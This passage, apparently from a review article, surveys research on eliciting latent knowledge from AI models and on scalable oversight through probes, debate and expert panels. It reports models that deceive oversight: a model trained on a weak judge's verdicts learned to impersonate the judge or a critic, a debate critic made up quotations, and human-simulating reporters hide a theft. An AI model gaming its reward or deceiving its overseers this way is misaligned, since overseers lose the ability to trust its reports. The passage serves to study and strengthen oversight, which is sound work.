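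The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better-informed person. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while a viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all 100 would pass the test but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

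A known-answer test can therefore expose a reporter that simulates someone who knows less than the tester, but not one that simulates the tester. AI assistance, including debate between models, could help testers learn more. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might not be enough, because training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that explains them to people.

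Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. This should favour the direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. If the predictor represented a room as atoms or fields, even counting the people in it would take a complicated translation. The human simulator would be no more complicated than before, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour it.

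Penalising computation time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor already did. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person's answer takes very little time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of difficult questions would solve this, and left it for further research.

Shortly after publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One went to Sam Marks, who proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the situation should change its answers only slightly.

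Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe because the video no longer shows the picture going up. Training could penalise such sudden changes.

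To do that, a developer needs to know which situations are similar, and the natural measure is how close the predictor's activations are. This measure can fail if the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, because inserting "not" into one of them changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes the situation described. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

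Each of these counterexamples identifies something a developer would have to know about a network before relying on the remedy, such as whether similar situations produce similar activations. Developers rarely know these things at present. None of the counterexamples shows that a remedy would fail on an actual network.

### Searching for consistency instead of using labels

Since human labels are part of the problem, researchers have also tried to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activations for $x^+$, and the average "No" activation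 from those for $x^-$, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less.

CCS then trains a linear probe $p$, which gives the probability that a text is true, to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

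Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for CCS, 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers adjusted for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels.

They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A method that reads latent knowledge should stay accurate when the model's answers get worse, as CCS did here, but most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, so CCS had little to correct.

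Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, $h$, which equals 1 or 0, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The first term is then $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for any such feature therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

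One of these features is what a person would believe, because someone who believes the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it isn't. The CCS loss therefore can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave a language model called Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

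A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The model still represented the review's sentiment, which appeared in plots of the activations as a less prominent grouping. CCS had found the most prominent feature that divided the examples in two, which in this case was what somebody in the prompt believed.

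*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent feature once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Its fix sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which can remove a feature such as "Banana". The modified method still needs truth to be the most prominent remaining feature.

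### Training where the answers are known

Probes can also learn from labels on questions that people can answer, the strategy Christiano and colleagues began with. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced *quirky* models to test whether such a probe still works when the model gives false answers. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiments on a different type of network, researchers trained the models to make systematic errors if and only if the prompt contained the word "Bob". They then trained linear probes only on prompts without "Bob". When applied to prompts with "Bob", the probes could recover the correct answers that the model no longer gave.

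Without "Bob", the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could have learned either and received the same score. The probes tracked the correct answer, which is some evidence that training can favour an honest reporter even when the labels don't require one.

The evidence is limited because the models had no incentive to hide anything, and the researchers had added the errors to networks that could already answer correctly. The researchers also knew the answers to the "Bob" questions, just as Cywiński and colleagues knew what their secret-keeping models were hiding. A harder test with the same models is whether a probe trained on easy questions can answer difficult ones (easy-to-hard generalisation).

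More recent studies show that a probe can look perfect on easy questions and fail on slightly different ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layer 4 onwards that were trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on other statements of the same kind. When the same facts were stated with a negation, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well.

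Someone who could check only the simple statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4. The early probes probably detected whether the words belonged together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not in France."

To test whether some published truth probes respond only to wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers that saw the wording of the statements but no activations. On most of the datasets, these classifiers did little better than guessing. The probes transferred substantially better than wording alone could explain, so they had found something more. But they didn't always transfer well. When the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said that one was smaller, the wording classifier got everything wrong, and the published probes scored 7 and 55 per cent.

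The failures that matter most for the diamond problem involve people's beliefs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is probably the closest thing in current models to a human simulator, since the model's answer depends on what the user believes.

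Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other types in base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants. A probe validated before that training could therefore stop working afterwards.

A probe can fail even when the model still has the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an analysis in which changing the context rotated and rescaled the direction that represents truth. A probe fitted in one context would then point the wrong way in another. The paper also cites a finding by Kumar that a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. To find the right direction again, the developer would usually need examples from the new context with known answers.

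### Letting a model label its own examples

The strongest results without human labels come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a language model label a set of examples so that each label is easy for the model to predict from the others. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it searches for labels that maximise

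$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\right) - I(D).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to one label given all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The sum is higher when the labels follow a single idea the model already has. The contradiction penalty is included because labelling everything "true" would also make each label easy to predict.

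The search typically starts from eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if $U(D)$ rises. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained on correct labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
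| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Telling which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

These results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct labels. They repeated the experiments with the labels removed from the files, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

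The task about bloggers is the most relevant because people are bad at it. Five annotators read pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly told which was which only 60 per cent of the time. Labels that imitated their judgements would have been about as accurate, so the method had found something other than what people would guess. This is direct evidence that elicitation can be more accurate than human judgement, at least when a model has seen huge amounts of relevant text and the answer is a familiar concept.

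Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. As expected, accuracy was no better than guessing. The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model, and nobody has shown that the truth about a hidden theft would be prominent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests elicitation methods under less favourable conditions. It compares several methods on base versions of Llama 3.1, including CCS, probes trained on easy questions, and a variant of Wen's method that relabels examples repeatedly and needs less compute.

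They first added distracting features to pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

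In the next test, the methods had to distinguish harmless computer commands from malicious ones when 99 or 100 per cent of the examples in the training set were harmless. Almost all had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The exception was a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

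The result on the larger model is a striking example of easy-to-hard generalisation, since comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. But an auditor without labelled examples of malicious commands could not have known that the probe worked on one model and did poorly on the other.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths, where 50 per cent means that the scores for opinions vary as widely. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task scored below 60 per cent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. High confidence therefore did not indicate that a question had a correct answer.

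Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped in places but didn't reliably solve any of these problems. The study didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used, and mixing maths with politics is rather artificial. The researchers also used some known answers to set up the probes, for example to choose the layer and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", so the results might have been worse without them.

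### What transfer experiments can establish

These experiments show that a method can work on cases whose answers it was never given. Probes trained on correct outputs recovered correct answers when a model's outputs were false. A probe trained on number comparisons detected malicious commands, and a model trained on its own labels beat human annotators at a task they found difficult. Training evidently does not always produce human simulators of the kind Christiano and colleagues describe.

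In every case, though, the researchers had the answers and withheld them from the method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. The successes also depended on truth being prominent in the model, the model representing the test cases much like the training cases, and someone choosing a suitable layer or prompt. When researchers broke one of these conditions, performance often collapsed. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

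To get closer to uncheckable questions, researchers could train a reporter on questions that novices can answer, then test it on questions that only graduates can answer, and then on questions that only leading experts can. If accuracy fell gradually, they could extrapolate the decline to estimate how well the reporter would do on even harder questions. The harder tests would expose a reporter that imitates novices, because it would fail as soon as the questions became too hard for novices.

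But a reporter that imitates leading experts would pass at every level and go wrong only on questions the experts can't answer, so a smooth trend up to that point doesn't rule out such a reporter. Extrapolating requires a reason to think the trend continues past the limit of human knowledge, which is where one would expect a reporter trained on human answers to change.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model to respond to evaluators of different abilities, with the level of oversight given as part of its input. Developers then ask the model to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. If it has learned that better evaluators notice more of the truth, it might report everything it represents. But it might equally have learned what each kind of human evaluator notices, and respond as if to the best one it met in training. The two models would respond the same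 way at every level of oversight that people can supply, so developers would still need a way to raise that level.

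## Scalable oversight: checking claims that no single person can check

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Applied to a readout, it extends verification by having several experts, or one person with AI assistance, test whether the content claim is true. They don't test the extraction method, because they should reach the same verdict if somebody had invented the claim instead of reading it out of the model.

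### Dividing a claim among experts

Some claims are hard to check only because no one person knows enough. To judge whether the length of DNA fragments in blood predicts Alzheimer's disease, you need a neurologist for the diagnoses, a laboratory scientist for the blood samples, a geneticist for the regions of the genome and a statistician for the analysis. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a general way of dividing up work, called factored cognition, in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

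Small error rates add up when a claim has many parts. If a claim depends on five parts, and a different expert checks each one and is right 95 per cent of the time, all five experts are right only about 77 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

Two experts can also miss a flaw when each knows only part of what is needed to see it. Suppose that long storage shortens DNA fragments in some regions of the genome more than in others. The laboratory scientist knows this but doesn't know that it matters to the analysis. The statistician knows that the ranks used in the analysis can't correct for uneven changes like this, but has no reason to worry about storage. Each approves their own part, and the claim passes. To catch the flaw, somebody has to ask the statistician what the analysis assumes and check those assumptions with the laboratory scientist.

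### From a critic to a debate

An assistant model can look for such flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find errors in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. The critiques therefore need checking too, and one way to do this is to let another model answer them.

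*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

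A debate can replace a huge number of checks with one, as in counting primes. Suppose a debater says how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the first debater splits it and gives a count for each part, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

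Irving and colleagues generalise this by treating the judge as a fast algorithm $H$ that accepts or rejects an answer to a question $q$ after reading the statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on. The debater arguing for "yes" can always win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

meaning that some opening statement has a good answer to every reply, and so on to the end. With perfect play, such debates can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one side's argument can reach only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

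Here is how an invented debate about the Alzheimer's claim might go. The judge is an educated person with no training in biology.

| Argument | What the judge can check | What the judge has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| For: a classifier based on fragment length scored 0.78 on 25 new people. | The score in the published results | The diagnoses of the 25 people |
| Against: the clinic stored patients' blood for longer, and storage shortens fragments. | The dates in the storage log | That storage has this effect, which both debaters accept |
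| For: the researchers converted the measurements to ranks, which cancels the effect. | That the analysis used ranks | That ranks cancel a uniform change, which both debaters accept |
| Against: the change isn't uniform, because one region that the classifier uses shortens faster. | That the classifier uses this region | Nothing yet, because the debaters disagree |
| Both: a laboratory measured that region and others in the same blood after one day and after three. | Which region shortened more | That the laboratory did the test properly |

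The judge needs very little biology to settle the last point, but has accepted several earlier claims without checking them. This is reasonable if a debater that detected a false claim would win by pointing it out, but dangerous if neither debater can detect it. For example, two copies of a model that wrongly treats ranks as cancelling every storage effect would never raise the subject.

The debaters also never discussed whether the network represented fragment length. They could argue about that too, but they would need an experiment on the network, such as swapping its activations, to settle it.

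### What happened when weaker judges used debate

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that in the standard version, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran both formats with human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

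Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with consultancy stayed roughly level, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. We can infer from the percentages that this group had 92 judges, so the 95 per cent interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47 to 68 per cent. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, with an interval of about 53 to 64 for the final figure, so debate probably helps.

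A judge's approval after a debate is still a weak check. If a judge is right 59 per cent of the time about both true and false claims, approval would raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.31, the figure for the poor extraction method in the nurse example, to only 0.39. Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Approval by such a group would raise the probability from 0.31 to 0.46. Discussion after the debate had no measurable benefit.

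Human judges also have predictable weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed judges' written reasons for 196 decisions in debates where one side used a biased argument. The judges sided with that debater 62 per cent of the time, and no kind of reasoning protected them from the bias.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading the debates that Carro and colleagues used, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85 to 79 per cent, a fall that could be due to chance.

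Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They had a model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defend its solution. The same model also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In their baseline, open consultancy, the solver defends its own answer without a critic. This makes the comparison fairer because no model has to argue for an answer it judges wrong. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

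| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

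With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing.

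None of these debaters had been trained to win debates. Such training could make them better at finding flaws or at fooling the judge, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, using only verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

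The model trained without a critic learned to cheat by impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained such text. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one, and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers, since $(74.7-72.6)/(77.3-72.6) \approx 0.45$. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the judge stayed reliable than that peak accuracy rose by two points, because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

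But in early runs, the critic won nearly every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic also made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge but not the normal one.

For very weak judges, a less adversarial format than debate may work better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by an average of 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge, but worsened them by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for two stronger judges.

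### When debate should favour the truth

Debate favours the truth only if a debater can find the flaw in a false argument and reduce it to a point the judge can decide correctly. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. The debaters must also have opposing interests, because if the judge could reward both for seeming honest, they might agree on the same lie.

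The main objection is that knowing an argument is false doesn't always help you find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater divides a false claim into 100 difficult steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who has to name the faulty step will guess correctly 1 per cent of the time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that this "obfuscated arguments problem" came up naturally in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

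One reply is to require debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computing power. But they consider the requirement a significant sacrifice. A model that writes code, for example, would have to document every piece of that code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

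Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution changes the opponent's task. The prover divides the claim into steps, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example with 100 steps, the estimator could give each a probability of 0.99. The prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, so on average it can't gain by challenging any of them. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can keep the prover from gaining on average without needing much more computing power than the prover.

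The estimator can also defeat some true claims by slightly lowering the probabilities of many steps. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to hold, lowering the probability of each step from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.37. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A programmer could provide one by running many overlapping tests, so that no single test is crucial. The method rejects true claims that have no stable argument, so a rejection isn't evidence that a claim is false.

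The proof itself is an example of a claim that few people can check. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors.

### When the person is part of the method

A person can also try to learn what a model represents by talking to it. Kim and colleagues propose conversational interpretability, in which the model works out what the person already knows and adapts its explanations. They call the person "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the conclusion depends on the person's replies as well as the model's.

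An error rate for this method therefore describes a person and a model together. If an experienced auditor finds nine out of ten planted facts by questioning a model and a novice finds five, neither 90 nor 50 per cent is the method's success rate. To estimate how well the method works for auditors in general, researchers need to test many auditors, not hold many conversations with one. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with language models. This is much cheaper, but it measures how well language models learn from the conversation, and people may learn less or learn something else.

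Kim and colleagues propose two ways to test what a person has learned, one for each of the two questions about a readout. In the first, the person predicts how the model's concept applies to new cases. The model assigns a value $c = f(x,y)$ to an input $x$ and an output $y$, the person estimates that value as $\hat c$ from the same input and output, and the researchers compare $\hat c$ with $c$. For example, someone who has learned that a model gives higher ratings to flowery language should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly.

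Predicting how a model rates flowery language tests knowledge of the model, regardless of whether flowery language is good. How much such a test shows about the model's internals depends on the concept. Someone who can predict the model's ratings may understand only its behaviour, but someone who can predict when a particular neuron will be active has learned something about what happens inside it.

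The second test is for cases where researchers can't look up $f$. It tests whether the content is useful by measuring whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning chess games. A player might improve because the conversation was good general coaching, without learning the model's concept, or might learn the concept perfectly and not improve. The grandmaster study marked answers against AlphaZero's own moves, so it was closer to the first test.

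Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while changing its internals, and comparing its explanations with the effects of each change. For example, an explanation that a feature plays no part in an answer is contradicted if removing the feature changes the answer.

### Using oversight and validation to improve each other

When experts have worked together to settle a claim, researchers can use it as a known answer for testing extraction methods. They could then test these methods on subjects too hard for any one tester to understand. As with planted facts, they would first have to check that the target model had learned the answer.

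The experts will sometimes be wrong, but their errors can help test an extraction method. Suppose later evidence shows that a panel is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A method that always gave the true answer would agree with the panel 90 per cent of the time. If a method agrees with the panel 97 per cent of the time, both must have been wrong on at least 7 per cent of the questions, so the method has reproduced at least 70 per cent of the panel's mistakes. One would expect this from the human simulator in the diamond example, but anyone who treated the panel's answers as the truth would miss it.

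A validated method can also provide evidence to human overseers. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations. They think this would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. A debater could then present a readout indicating that its opponent's activations represent the opposite of what the opponent is arguing.

A judge who can't read activations would need to know how often the method misses lies and how often it flags honest statements. Those error rates might change, because a model that learned to impersonate a judge when rewarded for it could also learn to lie without being flagged.

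The exchange becomes circular when models from the same family extract a claim, debate it and judge it. Suppose researchers build a verbalizer from a model, have two copies of that model debate the verbalizer's readout, and let a smaller model from the same family judge the debate. They then count a favorable verdict as a success for the verbalizer. If all these models share an error, for example about how storage affects DNA, a false readout can pass every stage. The verbalizer's record then improves just as it would if the readout were true, as the fuel gauge's record did when Roxanne checked the gauge against itself.

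Current experiments have some of these features. Kenton and colleagues used one model as both solver and critic and a close relative as the judge, and list this similarity as a limitation. In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater and the judge came from the same developer. Both teams could still detect shared errors because they had answer keys or computer tests, which wouldn't exist for the claims that most need oversight.

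Adding more AI judges may not help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time and the best panel of three 89.61 per cent. If three judges as good as the best one made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time, but the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues also found that when copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the minority gave up incorrect answers more often.

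Mixed panels are therefore a sensible precaution, but models from different developers can still share errors if they learned from the same texts. A better safeguard is to check a random sample of the approved claims without using any of the models. If a laboratory retested a random sample of 60 approved claims about biology and found no errors, the panel's error rate for such claims would probably be no higher than about 5 per cent, however closely related its members were. For claims about a model's intentions, the sample would have to come from model organisms.
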